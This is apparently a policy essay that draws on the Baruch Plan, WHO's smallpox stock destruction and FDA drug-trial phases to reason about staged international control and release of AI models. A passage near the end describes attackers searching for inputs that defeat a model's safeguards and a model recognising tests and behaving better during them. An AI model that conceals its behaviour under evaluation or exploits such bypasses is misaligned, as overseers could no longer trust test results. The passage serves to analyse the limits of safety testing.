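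The plan depended on two technical claims. One was that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling uranium would be enough to control the bomb. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron would do. The other was that the Authority could "denature" fuel by mixing in something that made it useless for weapons until a difficult process removed it. They thought a country that seized the denatured fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this kind of denaturing isn't technically possible. Some of the best-informed people in the world had therefore mistakenly classed an activity as safe. They did expect the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to change, and wanted the Authority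 to keep doing weapons research so that it would be the first to learn of any change.

### What the US would give up, and in what order

Acheson's committee described at least four points at which the US would disclose information. Physical control would pass to the Authority in a similar order, starting with raw materials.

| Point in the process | Information the US discloses | What the Authority takes over |
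|---|---|---|
| UN talks on the plan | Enough theory to judge whether it would work | Nothing yet |
| Authority comes into being | Most of the remaining science | Raw materials |
| Authority ready to run industrial plants | Technical know-how for production | Enrichment plants and reactors |
| Last stage | How to build a bomb | Explosives research and weapons |

The treaty could also require one step to be completed before another began. The consultants suggested, for example, that the Authority might have to certify that it had satisfactory control of raw materials before it took on certain other work. An official American plan of December 1945 had been looser. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it would have allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was finished.

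Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, the US would still be in a favourable position because it would have plants on its soil. They did not say when the US would stop making bombs. They treated the timetable as a matter for negotiation, which would affect whether other countries accepted the plan but not whether it would work. They were right about this, but getting other countries to accept the plan turned out to be most of the problem.

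### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority from the original report and added penalties. Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating material for one, and seizing an Authority plant. He wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

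Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted no veto over punishments for violating the atomic treaty, because a violator could build a bomb quickly. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The US would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

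Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order. A convention would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. They would also pass their own laws against violations within six months, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, adds that Gromyko wanted to wait until the ban was in force before considering how to enforce it.

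The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*. Gromyko made a small concession in July. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he said the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, though he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

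At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the total of twelve matches the Commission's membership.) The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. By March 1947, Gromyko was demanding that the US destroy its bombs before anyone signed a treaty, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

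### Why it failed

Historians and participants have blamed the order of the steps, the inspections, the veto and the insincerity of both governments.

The complaint about order is strong. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made it at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the US didn't know how far Soviet atomic research had got or how much uranium the Soviets had. Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have revealed both while the US kept its bombs, its factories and the option of walking away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, also asked why the US should go on making bombs through most of the process.

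Inspection was a related difficulty, and it's hard to imagine a system that both sides would have accepted. To reassure the US that no secret programme existed, inspectors would have had to see a great deal of Soviet territory, and what they saw could have guided an attack. The Soviets had some reason to fear this. Zaidi and Dafoe report that several senior American generals favoured using force to stop a Soviet bomb, and that American planners had great trouble choosing targets because they knew so little about Soviet sites. A survey of mines and laboratories would have given the planners much of the information they lacked.

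The public argued most about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann both saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the only sanction strong enough to matter would be war, and the other countries could go to war whatever the Council's voting rules were. Baruch was right that a response would have to be quick, but abolishing the veto would not by itself have made any country more willing to fight. He had already told the American public that the issue was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

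The remaining explanation is that neither government wanted the agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, working carefully on their negotiating position. In October 1946 a Soviet physicist, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that the delegation looked as if it opposed all verification. In November Stalin approved a call for special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's account treats this apparent concession as an attempt to look reasonable and deny the US any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not do so either.

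American commitment was weak too. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the US was negotiating for propaganda, and that Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that required real compromise. They think several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, and that better policymaking would not have saved it. The evidence about motives is the most persuasive, because it explains why concessions on the other points changed so little. But motives partly depend on what is on offer. Stalin had little reason to take seriously a plan that would leave his country exposed for years and be run by a body that Skobel'tsyn expected to be "in reality, probably… American".

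American officials also misjudged how long other countries would need to catch up. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, advised that others could do so within four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, usually said twenty. Groves controlled the secret information behind such estimates, including details of his own effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so he could win arguments by pointing to what his opponents didn't know. President Truman believed him. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Anyone deciding how long a leading AI developer can safely wait will need a similar estimate, and it may well come from people who hold secret information and favor a particular answer.

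### Why small steps help

A simple model illustrates how stages can help parties who distrust each other. Two countries want to make an exchange in which each gives up something it values at 60 and receives something it values at 100, so an honest exchange leaves each better off by 40. If they exchange everything at once, a country that takes the other's share and keeps its own gains an extra 60, which is the stake, *V*.

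Now they divide the exchange into *n* equal steps, and each will stop if the other cheats. Cheating at one step then gains only *V*/*n*. With ten steps that is 6, and each honest step is worth 4. A country that cheats at the first step gains 6 and loses nine further steps worth 36. In general, a country continues as long as

*V*/*n* < *F*,

where *F* is what it expects from cooperation after the present step.

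But at the tenth and last step, a country has nothing left to lose by cheating, so *F* is zero and cheating is the better choice. Both countries can work this out beforehand, so at the ninth step they already expect the tenth to fail. That makes *F* zero at the ninth step too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Cutting the exchange into smaller steps doesn't help, because even a tiny gain from cheating is more than zero.

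It helps if a country that cheats would lose some benefit that lasts beyond the exchange. Suppose that benefit is worth 10. With five steps, cheating gains a country 12, so the exchange still breaks down. With seven or more steps, cheating gains less than 9, so both countries do better by staying honest to the end.

Cooperation can also hold if the end is uncertain. Suppose that after each step there is a probability *p* of another one like it. The expected number of further steps is *p*/(1 − *p*), and each is worth 4, so future cooperation is worth more than the 6 gained by cheating if *p* is above 0.6.

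Cheating also has to be detected before the next step. If a country can cheat undetected for two steps in a row, it gains 12 instead of 6, and the lasting benefit of 10 is no longer enough to deter it. To address this, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed making unauthorised mines and plants illegal in themselves, so that finding one would give early warning.

The stages of Baruch's plan were far from equal. Suppose the American bombs make up 40 of the 60 points that the US has to give up, and that the US gives them up last. It would then gain 40 points by withholding them, four times the lasting benefit. The Soviet Union would give up its most valuable secrets near the beginning. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since it required the largest American sacrifice within three months and left the Soviet one for later. Under a fairer timetable, the US might have put some bombs or bomb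 material under joint guard each time the surveyors entered another Soviet region. That still wouldn't have solved the problem of what came after the last step.

The consultants insisted that the Authority should develop atomic power and supply isotopes as well as police atomic energy, partly so that countries would see a lasting benefit and want it to succeed. But they expected it to take several years before there was enough fuel for the power stations countries could run themselves, while the bomb was useful to its owner at once. In the model's terms, the benefit that might have kept countries from cheating was small and distant compared with *V*, which was large and immediate.

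The model simplifies a lot by assuming that each side knows what the other values, that mistakes never look like cheating, and that a broken exchange leaves both sides in the same position as before. In 1946, however, a breakdown could have left one side with the other's secrets and a reason to attack.

### Why model weights are harder to hand over than uranium

Uranium suits an exchange in steps because a country can give up a tenth of its stock and keep the rest. The country also no longer has the uranium it has moved to the Authority's warehouse.

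Model weights have neither property. A tenth of the file is useless, and one complete copy gives the receiver everything at stake. However many stages the parties arrange, the receiver goes from having nothing to having the model in a single step, so *n* is in effect 1. Splitting the key to encrypted weights, as MacAskill suggests, doesn't create smaller steps, because the last share needed still unlocks everything at once.

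The developer can also hand over the weights but keep a copy, and so give up nothing. Inspectors can watch an engineer delete a file, but that doesn't prove that no other copy exists, and a large model fits on a few storage drives. Hiding bombs in the 1940s would have been harder. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, argued that when the UN talks reached deadlock, the American stock was too small for the government to have hidden a significant number of bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stock at 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

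The 1946 consultants faced a similar difficulty. They divided the American monopoly into facilities, which could be transferred gradually under supervision, and knowledge, which nobody could take back once it was disclosed. They concluded that American security during the transition should depend increasingly on physical things. Model weights can be copied, as knowledge can, but someone who has them is much closer to a working AI system than a physicist with a formula was to a working bomb.

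A staged exchange in AI would therefore have to use something other than weights. Advanced chips are the best candidate, because people can count them and they can't be in two places at once. Two rival countries could each move a tenth of their chips into jointly monitored data centres, check the result, and then move another tenth. A hidden copy of the weights would then matter less, because its owner would have few unmonitored chips to run it on, though this protection weakens as models come to need less compute. A developer could also give foreign inspectors access for testing in stages, starting with its older models and moving on to its newest, though each stage would reveal something about its methods. A continuing supply of new models could provide the lasting benefit that the Authority lacked in 1946.

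Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies lead its development, it is already in use across the economy, and its accident risks are harder to picture than a ruined city. Nuclear weapons also bring diminishing returns once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more stops being useful. In the model, that would make *V* grow during the exchange, so the later steps would be more tempting than the earlier ones. But they think the great powers of 1946 had more sharply opposed interests than today's and knew less about each other. They also warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case. Their most encouraging lesson is that a frightening enough technology can win official support for a proposal that would normally sound naive, as the plan did when it became American policy within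 a year of the bomb's first use.

### From a bank of uranium to an inspectorate

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under it, the US, the Soviet Union and others would contribute uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency. The agency would store the material and make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The first contributions could be small, and no country would have to open its territory to worldwide inspection beforehand. This avoided the worst features of Baruch's timetable, but it left the US and the Soviet Union free to continue building bombs.

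Soviet leaders were sceptical, but they joined the negotiations, partly because they didn't want the US to dominate civil nuclear energy. The IAEA began work in 1957. Its bank of material never became important, because the main suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. Its inspections expanded instead, especially after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and required members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on their nuclear material. The treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

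The IAEA thus became mainly an inspectorate for plants that countries own themselves, which the consultants had said could not work alone. It has done better than they predicted, but it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991, when its inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on what the episode means for superintelligent AI, takes the comparison as a sign that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That seems right, but the IAEA succeeded largely by asking countries without the bomb to stay without it, and it never took a weapon from a leading nuclear power. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean an inspectorate like this, so they would need some other way to restrain the leading developers.

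A version of Eisenhower's bank eventually opened. In October 2019 the IAEA received the first uranium for a reserve at Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, paid for by voluntary contributions. The reserve was designed to hold about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel one large power reactor. A country that meets its inspection obligations can buy from it if its normal supply is cut off, which gives the country less reason to build its own enrichment plant. The agency owns the uranium, and a Kazakh factory stores it.

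## Smallpox virus: laboratories give up their stocks

Dozens of laboratories that held smallpox virus destroyed it or sent it away because an international body, the World Health Organization (WHO), asked them to. Creating the uranium reserve at Oskemen, by contrast, did not require any country to part with anything dangerous. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). WHO's vaccination campaign ended the disease's natural spread in October 1977, when the last natural case occurred in Somalia. After that, the most likely source of a new outbreak was virus stored in a laboratory.

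### From 75 laboratories to two

WHO started looking for laboratories that held smallpox virus in 1975, while it was still fighting the disease. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the history of eradication that WHO published in 1988, describes the search. WHO's staff wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched medical indexes for anyone who had published work on the virus. Of 181 countries, 176 replied. WHO found 75 laboratories with the virus, including one in Beijing, although China had not answered. In 1976 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, urged laboratories to destroy any stocks they didn't need. By July 1977, 57 of the 75 had destroyed or transferred their virus.

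| Date | Laboratories known to hold the virus | Of these, in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 | 29 |
| End of 1977 | 18 | 10 |
| End of 1978 | 13 | 8 |
| End of 1979 | 7 | 3 |
| End of 1980 | 6 | 3 |
| End of 1981 | 4 | 2 |
| End of 1982 | 3 | 1 |
| End of 1983 | 2 | 1 |

Three-quarters of the laboratories holding the virus gave it up in response to little more than a letter and a resolution. Most had kept it as a reference sample to compare with specimens from patients who might have smallpox, and it had little purpose once the disease was disappearing. Their staff were regularly vaccinated, and directors reasonably thought some of the other germs in their freezers were more dangerous. It had not occurred to them to throw the virus out.

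The remaining holders were more reluctant, but an accident changed some of their minds. In August and September 1978, ten months after the last natural case, virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England infected two people, one of whom died. Professor Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself. According to WHO's history, his death and the press coverage had a dramatic effect on the directors of several European laboratories. Five of the eight European holders gave up their stocks in the following year. In 1980 the Assembly urged everyone who still had the virus to destroy it or send it to one of four approved centres.

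Keeping the virus was also becoming expensive. In its 1969 guide, WHO asked for little more than a separate room with a vestibule. Ten years later it called for airlocks, showers, filtered air and sterilised waste. Even the two centres that eventually kept the virus needed more than three years to build and test new laboratories. These requirements must have discouraged a hospital laboratory with one old vial from keeping it.

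South Africa held out longest. Its health ministry dropped its objections to giving up the country's stock after scientists had cloned fragments that together covered the virus's whole genome. The fragments weren't infectious, so researchers could continue studying the DNA without keeping the virus. By the end of 1983, only one American and one Soviet laboratory officially held the virus.

WHO took nearly all of the states' reports on trust. The Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* points out that WHO had neither the authority nor the ability to verify them.

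### How the control works now

The laboratories gave up custody, but WHO didn't receive it. Two national institutions hold the stocks: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and, since 1994, VECTOR, a Russian research centre near Novosibirsk. WHO has a say over what the two centres do with the virus and can inspect them.

An advisory committee with members from every WHO region has overseen all research on the live virus since 1999. According to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), WHO can grant or refuse permission for a study, though publicly its role is only to advise. It sometimes refuses. In the round of proposals before the committee's 2014 meeting, WHO recorded approvals only for extensions of existing work, and the one new proposal failed.

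A 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years and publish the reports with sensitive details removed. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* (variola virus causes smallpox) explains that independent experts usually come when a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance. They can then enter areas that are hard to reach during live work, but they don't see the laboratory operating. The visits have not always been on schedule. VECTOR had none between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the covid pandemic.

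The arrangement faced its hardest test when the United States, one of the two custodians, left the World Health Organization (WHO). President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and CBS News' *U.S. completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reported that it took effect a year later, with more than $130 million in dues unpaid. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, had warned that the US would need to be in WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory. David Evans, a virologist who has twice inspected the American laboratory, thought withdrawal might not make a leak more likely, but he valued the inspections because they lowered suspicion of illicit work.

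The inspections continued anyway. WHO's experts visited VECTOR in November 2025 and CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the US left WHO. At CDC, WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to deal with lesser points. Evidently, a country can keep accepting inspections after it leaves the body that runs them. But the US let the inspectors in by choice, and WHO could have done little if it had refused.

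### The destruction that never came

WHO originally meant to destroy these last two stocks as well. In March 1986 one of its committees recommended destroying them in October 1987. Another committee later chose the end of 1993, but WHO put off that date too, after scientists raised concerns about public health and research. Member states agreed on a new plan in 1996. In 1999, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), the Assembly let both centres keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. It extended that permission in 2002. In 2011, Dawn reported a stormy debate in which the US and Russia wanted to keep their samples and other countries wanted them destroyed.

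In its latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for further research and planned its next review for 2029, or sooner if necessary, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

The research has produced two antiviral drugs against smallpox, which WHO listed in its report to the 2025 Assembly: tecovirimat, which the US approved in 2018, and NIOCH-14, which Russia approved in 2022. Some regulators have also approved them for mpox, a related disease that has spread widely since 2022. By 2019, however, the scientific case for keeping live virus had narrowed. The advisory committee still thought that work on antiviral drugs required it, but was divided over diagnostic tests and saw no need for it in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies it had already approved. In *Smallpox eradication*, a brief for the 2024 Assembly, the campaign group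 People's Health Movement argues for destroying the stocks, partly because inspectors keep finding things to improve at both sites. The group also doubts that countries would share vaccines fairly in an outbreak.

Postponement therefore wasn't just an excuse. But the two centres that hold the virus propose the studies that the committee judges, so they also supply many of the reasons for keeping it. Any body that lets a developer keep a dangerous AI model temporarily for safety research should expect the developer to do the same, because there will always be another useful experiment to propose.

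### Forgotten, hidden and rebuilt

WHO's count of laboratories had errors from the start. Several virologists told WHO in good faith that they had no smallpox virus and then found some. Forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. WHO's history warned that more might exist, because laboratories rarely empty their freezers completely and the people who remember what is in them eventually leave.

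By 2014 the US had been one of the two approved custodians of smallpox virus for more than thirty years. That year staff came across six old vials, forgotten in a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main centre for medical research. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reported that two contained live virus. Frieden, who then ran CDC, blamed poor inventory control and said someone should have destroyed the vials decades earlier.

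Deliberate concealment is harder to assess. An American intelligence assessment holds that Russia probably hides some smallpox virus for military use, according to Talk With Rattan's article. Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that other countries might have the virus too, particularly North Korea (*National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*). Inspections can't settle these suspicions, because inspectors visit only the two declared sites. Russia's openness about its laboratories is also in question for other reasons. *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reported that WHO and the US pressed Moscow for more information in October 2026, after a worker at a Siberian plague institute died.

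The reward for cheating has also grown. In 1969, WHO's consultants thought smallpox was unlikely to be used in a large attack on countries that vaccinated regularly. Countries have since stopped vaccinating their whole populations, so a secret stock is now a greater threat than when stocks were common. Similarly, if most AI developers agree to hold back, a hidden model could give its owner a bigger advantage over those who complied.

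Guarding the remaining stocks also doesn't protect against someone who can make the virus again. In 2017 an American company announced that a Canadian scientist had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA in an attempt to develop a safer vaccine, and the work was published in a journal in 2018. WHO's 1988 history had already said that molecular biologists could, with considerable and misguided effort, reconstitute the smallpox virus itself. In 2015 a group of experts convened by WHO concluded that the risk of smallpox returning "has changed", as quoted by People's Health Movement. WHO now has recommendations on who may make, hold and pass on the virus's DNA, and wants governments to put them into national law. Extending control from two laboratories to a whole industry is a much bigger job.

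The world can tolerate these gaps, including forgotten vials, partly because it can respond if the virus escapes. According to WHO's history, health services could readily contain an accidental case, as they did in Birmingham, and WHO keeps reserves of vaccine.

### What would carry over to AI models

The 57 laboratories that gave up their virus by July 1977 had very little use for it. A frontier model is often its developer's main product, so developers are more like the two custodians, which had active uses for their stocks and still hold them 40 years after a WHO committee first recommended destruction. On this record, a leading company is unlikely to surrender its best model just because an international body asks. It might surrender an older model that no longer earns much, which would be worthwhile because that model could still help someone carry out an attack.

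WHO also had some success with the more reluctant holders, and two of the reasons could apply to AI. The first is the cost of security. If anyone holding the weights of a dangerous model had to protect them against theft by a foreign state, many smaller companies and governments might prefer not to hold them. The second is the availability of a substitute, such as the cloned DNA fragments that satisfied South Africa. A country that can use a model through someone else's servers has less reason to possess the weights, and MacAskill's proposal offers non-members this kind of access. But the DNA fragments were a permanent substitute, whereas the owner of a server can cut off a foreign user at any time, so a government that relied on the model for its hospitals or defence would want a guarantee of continued access.

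The comparison is weakened further because a developer that hands over its weights may still have a copy. Even an honest developer could have one in a backup that its engineers have forgotten, like the forgotten vials at the National Institutes of Health, and anyone who found the file could make as many copies as they liked.

The largest difference between smallpox virus and AI may be how long it takes someone to rebuild what others have given up. The announcement about horsepox came 34 years after the last transfer of smallpox virus. Magma, Karnofsky's hypothetical AI company, expected a lead of six months to two years. An AI body that held the only copy of a model would need to use that short period well, for example by strengthening defences. It would also need some control over the chips and computing services that others would use to catch up.

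The arrangement between the two strongest states might carry over best to AI. Neither the US nor the Soviet Union had to hand its virus to the other, or to WHO, which must have made the arrangement much easier to accept than the Baruch Plan. The US and China could likewise keep their own most capable models, let the same inspectors visit both, and ask a joint committee to approve the riskiest uses. Other countries would have to accept a permanent disadvantage, and they would probably want more in return than they have had from smallpox research. In its report for the 2024 decision, WHO noted the advisory committee's view that countries had not had fair access to treatments and vaccines during the mpox outbreak.

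Such a deal would fall well short of a full managed roll-out, because the committee would depend on the two states to obey it. The smallpox committee has been able to refuse individual experiments, but the Assembly has so far always ended up letting the US and Russia keep the virus.

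## Medicines: what each phase of testing can show

Unlike WHO's smallpox committee, drug regulators can refuse a product, and courts will enforce the refusal. Regulators also have decades of practice in letting a few people try something risky, studying the results, and then letting more people try it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision, and it normally expects three phases of tests on people before a drug goes on sale. A fourth phase comes afterwards.

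### The four phases

FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for each phase.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Length | Main question | Share of drugs that stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much can the body tolerate? | About 30% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | What are the side effects, and what dose and design should phase 3 use? | About 67% |
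| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Does the drug help, and does it have rarer or slower side effects? | 70–75% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | What else appears once the drug is on sale? | – |

Sources differ on the share of drugs that pass phase 3. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that 57.8% did between 2011 and 2020, about twice FDA's share. Sources agree more closely on how many drugs get through the whole process. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports that a drug entering phase 1 had a 6.7% chance of approval in 2023, down from 7.9% in 2020. According to *Six decades of evidence*, between 80% and 91% of drugs have failed in clinical testing since the 1960s.

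Many of these drugs didn't work, which makes them easier to refuse. A frontier AI model usually does work, so a governing body would have to keep a useful product from waiting customers because of harm it might do.

FDA controls two points. Before phase 1, a company must submit its animal data, manufacturing details and study plan, and FDA has 30 days to review them. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, but it rarely does. After phase 3, FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug, normally based on evidence from two large controlled trials. Between these points, the company mostly decides for itself whether to continue, though it must report serious side effects and tell FDA about new study plans. The company also designs and pays for the trials, and it keeps ownership and custody of the drug throughout. It gives FDA only the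 evidence and the decision on release.

### Thalidomide and the power to refuse

Regulators owe much of this authority to thalidomide. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed about 10,000 babies, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs, before the company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961.

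Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, wasn't satisfied with the evidence that it was safe. At the time, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a fixed period, so she had to keep objecting. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval, and companies had to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The sixty-day rule in the 1964 Intelsat agreement, under which delay made approval easier, resembles the law that Congress had just abandoned for medicines.

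### What a trial without failures shows

If 3,000 people take a drug in phase 3 and none suffers liver failure, the drug may still cause it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) showed surgeons how to calculate the highest plausible rate of an adverse event that no one in a trial has suffered, using a rule the statistician James Hanley published in 1983.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one person escapes harm is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* people all escape, each independently of the others, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule finds the rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

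(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

At any higher rate, more than 95% of trials of that size would have turned up at least one case. The limit falls slowly as trials grow:

| People tested without a case | Highest plausible rate | Cases if a million people then take the drug |
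|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But surgeons had been reading too much into clean records. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 to 120 in 1,000, depending on the series.

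If a drug causes liver failure in one person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing this harm because no participant develops it. Among a million users, about 100 would.

In July 1997, for example, the FDA approved the painkiller bromfenac, sold as Duract, for use for up to ten days. No serious liver injuries had occurred in its trials. The manufacturer withdrew it eleven months later, after reports of four deaths and eight liver transplants. Nearly all of these patients had taken it for longer than ten days.

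The rule of three doesn't cover increases in harms that are already common. Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that no single case could have shown the drug was responsible. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial with a control group found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. The difference became clear only after eighteen months of use. The same difficulty would arise in a staged release of AI with harms such as fraud, which is already common. A governing body could detect a moderate increase only by comparing places or groups that had the system with similar ones that didn't.

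### Why the arithmetic fails for AI models

The rule of three assumes that later use resembles the trial and that failures are independent. The first assumption failed for bromfenac because some patients took it for too long. Both assumptions are much weaker for AI models.

Failures of an AI model are not independent, because every user has the same model. Patients' bodies differ, so a drug's rare side effects usually appear a few at a time, which gives a regulator the chance to step in. In April 2021, American health agencies paused use of Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. If a particular date or software update triggers a fault in an AI model, all the copies that encounter the trigger can fail on the same day, with no early cases to learn from.

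Shared faults also make a test less informative than its size suggests. The correlation between outcomes, *r*, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always identical. *n* test runs carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is only 0.01, 3,000 runs are worth about 97 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 3%. If the trigger for a fault never occurs during the test, even a million runs give no information about that fault.

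The assumption that test users resemble later users fails when some later users are attackers. Many people search for inputs that defeat an AI model's safeguards, whereas nobody in a drug trial is looking for the one combination of foods that makes the drug poisonous. If one input in ten million defeated the safeguards, three thousand ordinary users would almost certainly never find one. An attacker who tried a million random inputs a day would need about ten days on average, and could then publish the result. From then on, the failure rate among people who want the model to fail would be close to 100%. Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which experts attack the model, but a failed attack shows only that those experts could not defeat the safeguards in the time they had.

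Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This is Kokotajlo's worry about concealment. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, only 300 of 3,000 clean results are informative, and the highest plausible failure rate is ten times what the testers think. If it recognises every test, the results show only how it behaves in tests.

AI testers have some advantages over drug companies. They can run three million simulated conversations without putting a patient at risk, which would lower the limit to one in a million if the assumptions held. They can also repeat a test on exactly the same model and examine its internal workings. More testing helps a great deal with accidental faults that ordinary use would reveal, but much less with attackers and deception.

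### How slowly to adopt a risky technology

Trials can show how dangerous a product might be, but someone still has to decide how long it is worth waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model of that decision. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would come at a random time and damage every sector using the technology in proportion to how capable it had become. Some of those sectors would then be unable to switch back.

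Society learns whether a disaster is coming by waiting. In the model's worked example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. One year without a disaster lowers the probability only to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%.

If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

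Q_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the immediate gain, the new technology's output minus the old one's. On the right, μλ is the current chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket contains what a stuck sector permanently loses, which is the output it would have had from the old technology and any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, the two *g*s are growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

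In the example, the discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and a sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck. Solving the inequality with these figures gives the year in which a sector should switch:

| Damage as a multiple of output | New technology grows by 2.6% a year | New technology grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| 3 | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| 5 | Year 43 | Year 59 |

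The safest sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, but the dangerous ones should wait longer for it, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. When growth is fast, most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

Private firms would adopt the technology too early, because they would bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, but a regulator would need to know a lot to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a simpler rule is better than none. It would let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of high-risk sectors until the danger looks smaller. This suggests defining the stages of a managed roll-out by use as well as by number of users. For example, people might use a system for translation long before they let it run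 a power grid.

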